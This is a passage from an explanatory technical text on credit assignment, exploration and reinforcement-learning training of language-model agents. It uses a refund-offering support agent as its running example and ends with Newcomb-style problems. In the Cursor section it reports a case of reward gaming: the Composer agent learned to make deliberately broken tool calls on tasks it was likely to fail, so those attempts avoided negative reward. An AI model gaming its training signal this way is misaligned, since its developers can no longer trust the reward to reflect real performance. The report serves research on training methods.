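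Another method saves computation by running just one alternative. It draws another action from the policy, finishes the episode, and subtracts the new result from the original one. The difference equals the advantage on average, but any one comparison is unreliable. If chance events in a refund run and a store credit run are independent, the refund does better in 28% of pairs, does worse in 18%, and ties in 54%.

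Drawing the alternative from the policy also works better after a refund than after store credit. The alternative to a refund will almost always be store credit, which is the comparison the shop wants, but if the agent gave store credit, the alternative will usually be store credit again. To learn about refunds without waiting for one, developers have to force the refund in the rerun.

### Removing or replacing one contribution

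When several language-model agents work together, an obvious test is to leave one out. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, call their version CCPO and apply it to a pair in which a "Thinker" writes some reasoning and a "Solver" uses it to answer. The Thinker's score is

$$\Delta_i=R_{\text{joint}}-R_{\neg i},$$

where $R_{\neg i}$ is the reward when the Solver answers alone. This introduces no systematic error into training as long as the solo result does not depend on what the Thinker wrote in that run.

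When trained with GRPO, all four models scored higher on the main mathematics test with CCPO than with a shared reward, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On a set of competition problems, CCPO raised one model's accuracy from 20% to 35% but lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. CCPO also used extra computation, so the comparison was not quite even.

Removing a message measures the value of saying something instead of nothing, which may be very different from the value of one message over another. Suppose only 30% of customers would be satisfied if the support agent made no offer. Compared with no offer, a refund is worth 0.40 and store credit 0.30, but their advantages are 0.099 and −0.001. As estimates of advantage, both removal scores are too high by 0.301. They still rank the offers correctly, and an equal shift for every action does not bias the average training update. But the scores should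 not be compared with those from another step, where removal might cause a much smaller shift.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace the message instead. Their method, C3, goes back to a recorded point, draws $n$ alternative messages from the policy, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. If $\hat Q_j$ is the average result of alternative $j$, and all alternatives get the same number of runs, its score is

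$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\hat Q_k.$$

On a two-agent team, C3's ranking with four runs per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement) with a reference that used 16 runs per alternative. Two independent references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest correlation this test could show. A critic trained on the same runs as C3 reached 0.29.

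C3 still depends on the policy to propose the alternatives. If the policy chooses a refund 1% of the time, four draws have only a 3.9% chance of including one. Developers would have to add such a rare deviation to the alternatives themselves.

### Twin runs with the same luck

A rerun differs from the original in the chosen action and in all the random draws that follow it. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called TWICE that removes much of the difference in the random draws. The agents in the study answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool and the grading are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the language model.

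Software can sample a token by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each option's temperature-adjusted logit and choosing the option with the highest total. This gives exactly the usual softmax probabilities. TWICE saves the random numbers, changes one decision, and reuses them for everything afterwards. It labels each number by turn, line and position within the line, so that a longer alternative does not misalign all the later numbers.

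The difference between the twins' results has the right average however closely the twins match. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(D_{\text{twin}})=(1-\rho)\operatorname{Var}(D_{\text{independent}}),$$

where $\rho$ measures how closely the twins' results move together. Imagine a simulated customer for whom shared luck works perfectly, so that anyone whom store credit would satisfy is also satisfied with a refund. The refund then does better in 10% of pairs and never does worse. The variance falls from 0.45 to 0.09, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.8.

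In Surio and colleagues' experiments, $\rho$ averaged 0.57. They estimated the true advantages of 1,036 decisions, using 128 runs for each, to see how often each method got the sign wrong. They counted errors only for decisions with an advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction. They also trained two models with each method and measured the models' accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Method | Wrong-sign scores | Average accuracy, 3-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy, 7-billion-parameter model | Generated tokens, relative to GRPO |
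|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.8% | 37.4% | 42.0% | 1.0 |
| One independent alternative | 21.7% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 1.7 |
| *VinePPO* | 18.6% | 40.8% | 44.8% | 3.2 |
| TWICE | 6.9% | 42.7% | 46.5% | 1.7 |

TWICE improved on GRPO by 5.3 and 4.5 percentage points on the two models. The extra computation explains little of this gain, because doubling the number of GRPO runs added only 0.7 points for each model. When Surio and colleagues gave the twins independent randomness but left the rest of TWICE unchanged, the smaller model lost 1.5 points and its share of wrong signs rose to 20.4%. But more accurate signs do not always produce better agents. Comparing branches of a search tree gave the wrong sign in 24.9% of cases, yet the best method of this kind trained the smaller model to 41.0%, slightly better than VinePPO.

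Sharing luck helps less when the decision matters more. The average $\rho$ was 0.72 for decisions whose advantage was below 0.05 in absolute value, but 0.21 for those above 0.4, because a consequential decision soon leads the twins into different situations. Surio and colleagues used tasks with at most eight searches and have not yet tested agents that make dozens of tool calls.

TWICE draws its alternatives from the current policy, so it has the same difficulty with rare actions as the other rerun methods. If the alternative matches the original, the score is zero and there is no rerun. An agent that chose its offer with a single token would draw the same offer again about 98% of the time. Shared luck makes a comparison with a refund more precise, but the agent still has to draw the refund, which is rare, or a developer has to force it.

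### Restored states and text logs

A rerun is only as good as the copy it starts from. Zhang defines the effect of a choice as the expected difference in reward between the action $a$ that the agent took and a reference action $a'$, both starting from the same state $z$:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)-R(a')\mid z\big].$$

The definition also has to specify how the agent behaves after the action, when the episode ends, how the reward works and how randomness enters, since changing any of these can change the answer. Zhang proves that if developers restore the same state before each action and keep these rules the same, the average difference between paired runs has no systematic error. The two runs can use the same random draws or separate ones, which affects the variance of the difference but not its average.

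Rerunning an agent from the same state requires restoring more than the text. Feeding the transcript back into the model may not exactly reproduce its internal state, partly because of the rounding differences that also cause variation at temperature zero, and it doesn't undo changes to a database. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to see how much they vary, and Chen and colleagues give a similar test for teams of agents. A rerun is exact if the record includes everything that affects what happens next, or if the missing parts are random and the rerun draws them afresh from the right distribution. Otherwise, the rerun isn't guaranteed to be exact.

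Zhang shows how serious a hidden factor can be with a small counterexample. Let $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose the agent's action always equals $Z$, although the log doesn't record $Z$. The text before the action is always the same, and the reward is always 1. Two different worlds would produce this log:

| Hidden $Z$ | Action taken | Observed reward | Reward for the other action, world 1 | Reward for the other action, world 2 |
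|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world 1, action 1 always earns a reward and action 0 does so half the time, so choosing action 1 instead of action 0 has an average effect of +½. In world 2, the reward rates are swapped, so the effect is −½. Both worlds produce identical logs, so it is impossible to determine from the text, action and reward alone whether action 1 helps or harms. Neither more data of the same kind nor a more capable model reading the transcripts would help.

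The example works because the hidden factor determines the action. If the agent had chosen at random with known probabilities, both actions would have occurred for both values of $Z$, and comparing the average rewards would have shown which action was better.

### When the customer is part of the state

A live customer's mood, patience and memory are part of the state, and software can't restore them. The shop can still learn the average effect from random draws across many customers, but that doesn't show what caused the outcome in any one conversation.

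Even an unlimited number of random refunds would leave a wide range of possibilities. If 70% of customers are satisfied with a refund and 60% with store credit, switching from credit to refunds might satisfy an extra 10% of customers and lose none, or satisfy an extra 40% and lose 30%. For a satisfied customer who received a refund, the probability that store credit would have failed is therefore somewhere between 14% and 57%.

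The shop could ask a language model to simulate the customer, or to read the transcript and judge which step mattered. Zhang treats simulated comparisons as specific to the model that produced them, and judges' scores as predictions or proxies, unless someone has checked them against real interventions. Either method might help developers decide what to test next, but if the simulated customer wrongly prefers store credit, every rerun would repeat the error.

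Reruns are more useful for explaining why the agent offered the refund. Suppose that at step 12 the agent read a note in its memory that refunds settle this kind of complaint. Developers could restore copies of the model's context, memory and tools from just before step 12, then run the agent 1,000 times with the note and 1,000 times without it, stopping each run before any message reached a customer. If the agent offered 400 refunds with the note and 10 without it, the note would clearly have raised the chance of a refund. The developers would then know which step to change to get more or fewer refunds, but they would still need real customers to find out which they should want.

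## How training on its own deviations changes an agent

Suppose the shop now trains the support agent on its own conversations, using each customer's reaction as the reward. Every update changes how often the agent offers refunds, and so how many refunds the next batch of conversations contains. A rare action can become even rarer under this training, even when it is the better one, because the agent gets few chances to learn that it is better.

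### Slow learning about rare actions

Developers usually train language models with policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely when a high reward follows it. In the one-decision example, let $p$ be the probability of a refund and $\theta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, and suppose training can change only $\theta$. After a conversation with reward $r$, the method changes $\theta$ by $\eta\, r$ times the slope of the chosen action's log-probability, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The slope is $1-p$ for a refund and $-p$ for store credit. If refunds satisfy a share $q_B$ of customers and store credit a share $q_A$, the average change is

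$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]=\eta\big[p(1-p)\,q_B-(1-p)p\,q_A\big]=\eta\,p(1-p)(q_B-q_A).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099 when the agent offers refunds 1% of the time and 0.25 when it offers them half the time. For the same difference in reward, the agent therefore learns about 25 times more slowly in the first case. Learning is slow because successful refunds are rare, even though each one moves the log-odds 99 times as far as a successful offer of store credit.

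The probability grows even more slowly than the logit. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change $\varepsilon$ in a token's logit changes its probability by about $\varepsilon\,p(1-p)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ therefore applies twice, once to the logit and once to the probability, so a 1% refund rate grows about 640 times more slowly than a 50% one. On the average path from 1% to 50%, nearly half of the training is needed to get from 1% to 2%.

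Chance can also make the agent favor the worse action. Over 10,000 conversations at a 1% refund rate, the changes to the log-odds add up to $9.9\eta$ on average, with a standard deviation of $8.3\eta$. The total has about a 12% chance of being negative, which would make the better action rarer. Subtracting a baseline of 0.601 from each reward reduces that chance to about 2%.

When a rare token comes up, the large training step it causes can disturb other tokens, because they all depend on the same weights. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) checked whether a training step raised the probability of the tokens it was supposed to reinforce. For tokens with a probability above 0.75, it did so slightly less than half the time. Giving rare tokens less weight greatly reduced these errors, but it would also slow learning about refunds.

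### How a deviation becomes a habit

Once refunds become more common, the agent gets more data about them and their probability rises faster. This is welcome if refunds caused the good results. But because GRPO gives every token in a run the same score, it also reinforces odd choices that happened to occur in a successful run.

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, looked for errors that received positive credit during the first 50 GRPO updates of a small mathematics model. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in answers that scored above their group's average. At the checkpoints they examined, between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside marked errors received positive credit.

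Their remedy, called TACO, reduces the positive credit of tokens that are much more surprising than the model's usual choices in that context. For a token with probability $p$, the risk score is

$$r^{\text{tail}}=\ln\alpha-\ln p-H,$$

where $H$ is the average surprise over the tokens the model might have chosen, and $\alpha$ sets the threshold. If the score is positive, TACO multiplies the credit by $1-\lambda(1-e^{-r^{\text{tail}}})$, so it never removes more than a share $\lambda$. Average accuracy on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 31.8% for one model and from 40.6% to 43.8% for a larger one.

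TACO could still eliminate refunds. If the agent chooses its offer with a single token, a refund offered 1% of the time has a score of $4.55+\ln\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the refund would lose almost the maximum share of its positive credit. TACO leaves penalties unchanged, and a failed refund falls further below the average reward of 0.601 than a successful one rises above it. If TACO removed more than about 36% of the positive credit, training would on average make refunds rarer, even though they satisfy more customers.

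Trivial deviations can also gain weight when the training method divides each score by the group's standard deviation. Suppose nine runs get a reward of 1.00 and a tenth gets 1.01 for being slightly shorter. The tenth run's score is then 3, the same as if it had succeeded and the other nine had failed. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this kind of distortion as its reason for not dividing by the standard deviation.

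### How training removes variety

Researchers usually measure the variety in a model's choices by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Entropy is the average surprise that TACO uses. In the refund example, it is 0.056 when the agent offers refunds 1% of the time and peaks at 0.693 when it makes the two offers equally often. If training raises the refund rate to 99%, entropy falls back to 0.056. The agent then varies its offers as little as it did at the start, but store credit is now the deviation.

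Wang and colleagues show that raising the logit of token $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\varepsilon\,p_k\,(H+\ln p_k).$$

Rewarding a token therefore increases entropy if the token's probability is below $e^{-H}$ and decreases entropy if it is above. With two actions, the threshold is 50%. In their view, this explains why entropy often collapses when training keeps rewarding responses the model was already likely to give.

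Related theory predicts that entropy falls when more probable tokens tend to have higher advantages. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this prediction correlated only weakly with measured entropy changes. The paper suggests this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) than developers use. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, got much better predictions from the changes in the logits themselves, correctly predicting whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 comparisons between successive checkpoints. The arithmetic linking logits to entropy therefore seems sound, but predicting the logit changes from the rewards is harder.

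Some of the variety that training removes is useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. As GRPO training went on, the model rarely chose these words when they were unlikely and used them mainly where it was already confident of them. Simply rewarding entropy made matters worse, because it also encouraged irrelevant words.

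Huang and colleagues instead protect only plausible rare tokens. At each position, their method, Lp-Reg, ignores tokens whose probability is at most 2% of the top token's. When one of the remaining rare tokens occurs in a low-scoring answer, a penalty discourages training from driving its probability towards zero. They compared methods by their best average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. These are the results for training on the current model's own answers:

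| Training method | 14-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 48.6% |
| GRPO with an entropy reward | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Lp-Reg | 60.2% | 52.5% |

When Huang and colleagues removed the filter for implausible tokens, training collapsed. But a filter based on probability alone can't distinguish a valuable rare action from noise. With the same setting, their filter would not protect the refund, because the refund's 1% probability is below the cutoff of 1.98% (2% of store credit's 99%).

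Rewarding successes and penalizing failures affect the variety of a model's answers differently. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models on each signal separately. Rewarding correct answers made the first attempt more accurate but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would be right. Penalizing wrong answers improved both. Penalizing failures also has risks, however. In a case study of one model, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that prolonged training on failures alone led to improbable and sometimes garbled text, while prolonged training on successes alone led the model to give only a final answer with no reasoning.

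Training can reduce the variety of a model's solutions even as it improves accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained each of two models once with each of six methods, and grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by strategy. The effective number of strategies fell in every case, to between 83.7% and 99.9% of its original value. With one method, the larger model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 36% to 71%, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell from 94.8% to 89.6%. Total entropy predicted accuracy poorly, and token entropy was generally higher in wrong answers than in correct ones, so some of the lost entropy may not have been useful.

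The narrowing may be partly due to which problems a model learns from. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that training concentrates on problems the model already solves often, and that learning some problems can hurt performance on others. It proposes training only on problems with low success rates.

The loss isn't inevitable. When Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer 2, both the average result and the best of several attempts improved on tasks held back for testing. But Cursor also saw the agent develop narrower habits, such as using only the terminal tool, and occasionally added rewards to discourage them.

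### The hot stove effect

Suppose an agent tries refunds three times and stops offering them for good if fewer than 60% of those customers are satisfied. It will do so if refunds satisfy none or one of the three. With a true satisfaction rate of 70%, the probability is

$$0.3^3+3\times0.7\times0.3^2=0.216.$$

The agent therefore abandons the better action 21.6% of the time, and it can never discover the mistake because it stops offering refunds. If refunds really satisfied only 50% of customers, a lucky start would lead the agent to keep offering them half the time, but further trials would reveal the error.

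Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They use the effect to explain why people and organizations may seem averse to risk and change when they have simply learned from experience.

The effect also lowers agents' average estimate of the success rate. Suppose a thousand agents follow the rule above, and those that keep offering refunds eventually learn the true rate of 70%. The 216 that stop will have seen an average success rate of 29%, so the average estimate across all thousand will be 61%.

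Waiting longer before deciding helps, but that takes time when refunds are rare:

| Refunds before the decision | Conversations needed on average at a 1% refund rate | Chance of abandoning refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 21.6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

The problem persists even when a learner chooses a disliked option less often instead of dropping it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to this kind of learning, which includes policy gradient training. If a run of unhappy customers cuts the refund rate from 1% to 0.5%, the next 10,000 conversations will contain about 50 refunds instead of 100, so the agent will recover more slowly. A lucky run that doubles the rate will give the agent twice as much data with which to correct itself.

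Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a general version of this result for learners that meet two conditions. A better record must never make an option less likely to be chosen, and the results of an unchosen option must not affect the choice among the others. The recorded average for each option is then too low in expectation, unless the number of times the learner tries the option doesn't depend on that option's own results. Common learning rules meet these conditions, including choosing the best option so far except during epsilon exploration.

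The bias affects good and bad options alike. In their simplest example, a learner tries two options once each and then repeats the one with the better result, choosing option 1 if there is a tie. If the true success rates are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the biases are

$$-\tfrac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2\quad\text{and}\quad-\tfrac12\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

If store credit is option 1 and refunds are option 2, the expected recorded averages are 51.6% and 65.8%, while the true rates are 60% and 70%. A shop that compares simple averages from a learning agent's log will therefore tend to underestimate both offers. Inverse propensity weighting avoids this bias if the log includes the probability used at each decision and that probability never reaches zero. It can't recover the information the agent lost by making fewer refund offers.

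### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor's Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains it on users' reactions with a policy gradient. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

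$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model should make suggestions only when that chance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Assuming the same number of opportunities, the total number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

This reward can produce a hot stove effect. When Tab shows nothing, nobody learns whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. If the model becomes too cautious in some situation, it will collect less of the data that could correct the mistake.

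Cursor retrains Tab frequently because the policy gradient formula assumes that the training data come from the current policy. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The refund example shows what can go wrong with older data. Suppose the agent now offers refunds 5% of the time but trains on a log from when it offered them 1% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no correction for the different propensities, the average change in the log-odds is proportional to

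$$0.01\times0.95\times0.70-0.99\times0.05\times0.60=-0.023.$$

Fresh data would give +0.005. Training on the old log makes refunds less likely again because the log contains so few of them. Subtracting the current average reward corrects the direction, but the agent then learns about a quarter as fast as it should.

For Composer, the full cycle takes about five hours, uses billions of tokens from users' sessions, and includes tests for whether the new version has become worse. Jackson and colleagues write that this speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, that is, generated by the model being trained. They add that even these data are noisy enough to require large batches, and that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In the live comparison, besides the improvements in edits and follow-up messages, latency (the time users wait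 for a response) fell by 10.3%.

The training also taught Composer a way to avoid bad scores. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made a broken tool call, so those attempts never received a negative reward. Composer then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

An action left out of the training data can become more common without ever earning a reward. When training penalizes one token, the softmax spreads the lost probability over all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If developers exclude broken calls from the data for a task where every kind of valid attempt usually fails, training pushes down all the valid attempts, and broken calls that were once rare can become common.

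The other fault was Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. The reward never made asking more questions a worse choice, so without a correction Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits.

### Errors that stay in the context

An agent's past actions remain in its context, so they can influence its next ones even when its weights stay the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires almost no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

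Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, to separate the effect of errors from that of a long context. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of mistakes in the history rose. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest it arises because models learn to produce a likely continuation of the text they are given.

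They tested several remedies. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept their accuracy stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped, but this works only when the model no longer needs anything from the older turns. Asking models to check their earlier answers didn't solve the problem. It helped one family of models at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and the Qwen3 models often made mistakes in them.

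Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 48% and 33% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledged that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

An explicit error message may not prevent repetition either. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) on simulated tool calls and program repair. When the models chose among four actions, the average probability they gave to the failed action rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the harness recorded the failure. Training on a failure, rather than putting it in context, would normally make the action less likely.

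Gumaan then changed the tool's response so that it reported neither success nor failure. The presence of the failed call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, so misreading the error message was at most a small part of the problem. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, but an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt caused the most repetition, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the error. With greedy decoding, the same context gives the same action, so the agent has no chance to deviate usefully.

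More capable models are also affected by how the error is described in the record. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents in 319 situations after they had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the researchers measured the share of the next few values that these models got right. A note that truthfully identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. When the history instead falsely showed that the agent had already saved the correct value, the share fell to 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited history.

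A second test varied both the database and the message about it. When a change to the database was missing, the rate of completed tasks was 45% with a message that truthfully reported failure and 28% with one that falsely reported success. When the change was present, the success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%. So if the support agent issues a refund by mistake, the harness should keep a truthful record that the refund was issued. Deleting the mistake from the conversation would not bring the money back, and the agent might then issue a second refund or also promise store credit.

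## When the outcome depends on the policy as well as the act

So far in the refund example, customers have reacted only to the offer in front of them. Many counterparts also react to what they expect the agent to do, based on their own dealings with it or what others tell them. A rare deviation then shows what an action achieves when they expect something else, and the same action might have a very different effect if the agent took it routinely.

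*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to travel quickly without collisions. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. Careful days are slower but have fewer accidents, and careful driving comes out better in the experiment. But once many of these cars are on the road and always drive carefully, other drivers learn that the cars rarely take risks, and they cut in. Journeys then take much longer than they did on careful days in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears too. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers do bully timid self-driving cars.

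A deviation can also make a harmful action look good. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that applies for a job as a security guard and occasionally takes a random action. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code. A random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. But an agent that stole as a matter of policy would seem untrustworthy and wouldn't get the job. If the agent judged theft by its random thefts alone, it would conclude that stealing is worthwhile.

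The support agent could have the same problem. Suppose customers tell each other how often the shop gives refunds, and expect more as refunds become more common. Suppose also that each extra percentage point in the refund rate lowers satisfaction with either offer by 0.2 points.

| Share of customers offered a refund | Satisfied with store credit | Satisfied with a refund | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
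| 1% | 59.8% | 69.8% | 59.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 100% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Satisfaction is always ten points higher with a refund than with store credit, but overall satisfaction falls as refunds become more common. From a log with a 1% refund rate, inverse propensity weighting would predict that about 70% of customers would be satisfied if everyone got a refund, when the true figure is 50%. The prediction would be wrong even with perfect propensities and any number of records. Deviating more often doesn't help either, because making each choice half the time, which gave exactly the right answer in the example with the bank details, still shows a ten-point advantage for refunds here.

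### Newcomb's problem as a learning task

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next situation depend only on the current situation and the action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as one in which the reward and the next situation can also depend directly on the agent's policy $\pi$. The process is continuous if this dependence has no sudden jumps. Bell and colleagues expect many real cases to be continuous, for instance when a counterpart estimates the agent's policy from a sample of its actions. Unlike most game theory, the model doesn't assume that each player rationally chooses the best response to the others. This matters for the self-driving car, because most people probably don't reason rationally about rare, serious events such as crashes.

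The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

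In Bell and colleagues' version, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the transparent box contains 5. The agent one-boxes with probability $p$. The predictor knows $p$ but can't foresee the agent's random draw, so it fills the opaque box with probability $p$. The two actions then have the values

$$q_\pi(\text{one-box})=10p,\qquad q_\pi(\text{two-box})=10p+5,$$

and the policy as a whole earns

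$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p.$$

Under any given policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. But the best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10, while always two-boxing earns only 5. Suppose an agent one-boxes 99% of the time. It earns 9.95 on average, but 14.9 on the rare occasions when it two-boxes, so it two-boxes more often. Each such change lowers its average earnings. Once it two-boxes 99% of the time, it earns 5.05 on average and only 0.1 when it one-boxes, which seems to confirm that the switch was right.

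Bell and colleagues study value learners, which estimate the value of each action and favour the highest, but policy gradient training can fail in the same way. The formula for the average change in an action's log-odds, applied to one-boxing, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]=\eta\,p(1-p)\big[10p-(10p+5)\big]=-5\,\eta\,p(1-p).$$

This is negative for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so on average training makes one-boxing rarer. The formula compares the two actions' rewards under the current policy and leaves out how changing the policy changes both rewards.

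The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor predicts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent those versions. If the predictor were right about 90% of individual acts, including deviations, one-boxing would earn 9 on average and two-boxing 6, and a learner would come to prefer one-boxing. Deviations mislead the agent in the other version because the predictor anticipates the policy but not the deviation.

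### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. Formally, for every situation $s$,

$$\{a:\pi(a\mid s)>0\}\subseteq\arg\max_a q_\pi(a\mid s).$$

In Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always two-boxing is ratifiable. If an agent that always one-boxes unexpectedly two-boxed once, it would get 15 instead of 10, so one-boxing looks like a mistake given the agent's own policy.

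A problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose $a$ or $b$. Each gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing $a$ and always choosing $b$ are both ratifiable, since deviating alone earns nothing. Choosing $a$ one-third of the time is also ratifiable, but earns each copy only two-thirds of a point on average.

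Bell and colleagues prove that if a value learner's policy converges, it converges to a policy that is ratifiable in every situation the agent visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions. The agent must eventually choose an action with the highest estimated value almost all the time, and if its policy converges, its estimates must approach the true values under that policy. In continuous processes, common methods such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition if they store a separate value for each action in each situation, reduce their learning rates suitably and never stop exploring. A value learner that meets both conditions can't converge to one-boxing.

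A weaker result applies if the agent stops exploring. All the actions that the final policy still takes must have equal value, but an action it never takes may be better. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation meets this condition, including one-boxing. An agent that started with one-boxing and never deviated could keep earning 10, while continued exploration would lead it away from one-boxing, the better policy.

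Every continuous Newcomblike process has at least one ratifiable policy, but learners don't always reach it. In the problem Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and earns 10 if Death goes to the other one. Death knows the agent's policy and picks each city with the same probability as the agent does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. An agent with epsilon exploration that fades over time can't settle on this policy, because it always strongly favours one city, and Death will then probably go there too.

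Softmax choice can produce an even mix, and in experiments on a similar problem it usually found the right probabilities if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an equal mix, and learning tends to move a softmax agent away from that mix when it gets close. They prove that the policy almost surely never converges if the agent explores forever, uses the same learning rate for every action and reacts ever more sharply to small differences in estimated value, as it does when the temperature falls towards zero. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, their simulated agents with epsilon exploration kept switching between actions in ever longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that even the long-run share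 of each action never settles.

Other researchers study such environments under the name performative reinforcement learning. They call a policy performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces, which amounts to being ratifiable in every situation. A performatively optimal policy earns the most once the environment has reacted. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example in which the optimal policy earns more than a stable one. Algorithms in this field typically look for a stable policy by retraining on data from the latest version and deploying the result, much as Cursor does with its coding agent. Fresh data prevents errors from old logs, but in Newcomb's problem this cycle would still end in two-boxing.

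Most of these methods need the environment to change smoothly with the policy. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) drops that assumption and has the agent draw a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode. A learning algorithm can then always approach what Mandal calls local stability, where no change looks worthwhile when each situation is weighted by how often the current policies visit it. Global stability also rules out larger changes that would lead to other situations, and Mandal constructs a case in which a mixture is perfectly stable locally but no mixture is stable globally. Both definitions compare policies in the current environment, before anyone reacts to the change, so neither guarantees a high return.

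### Does the learner make a mistake?

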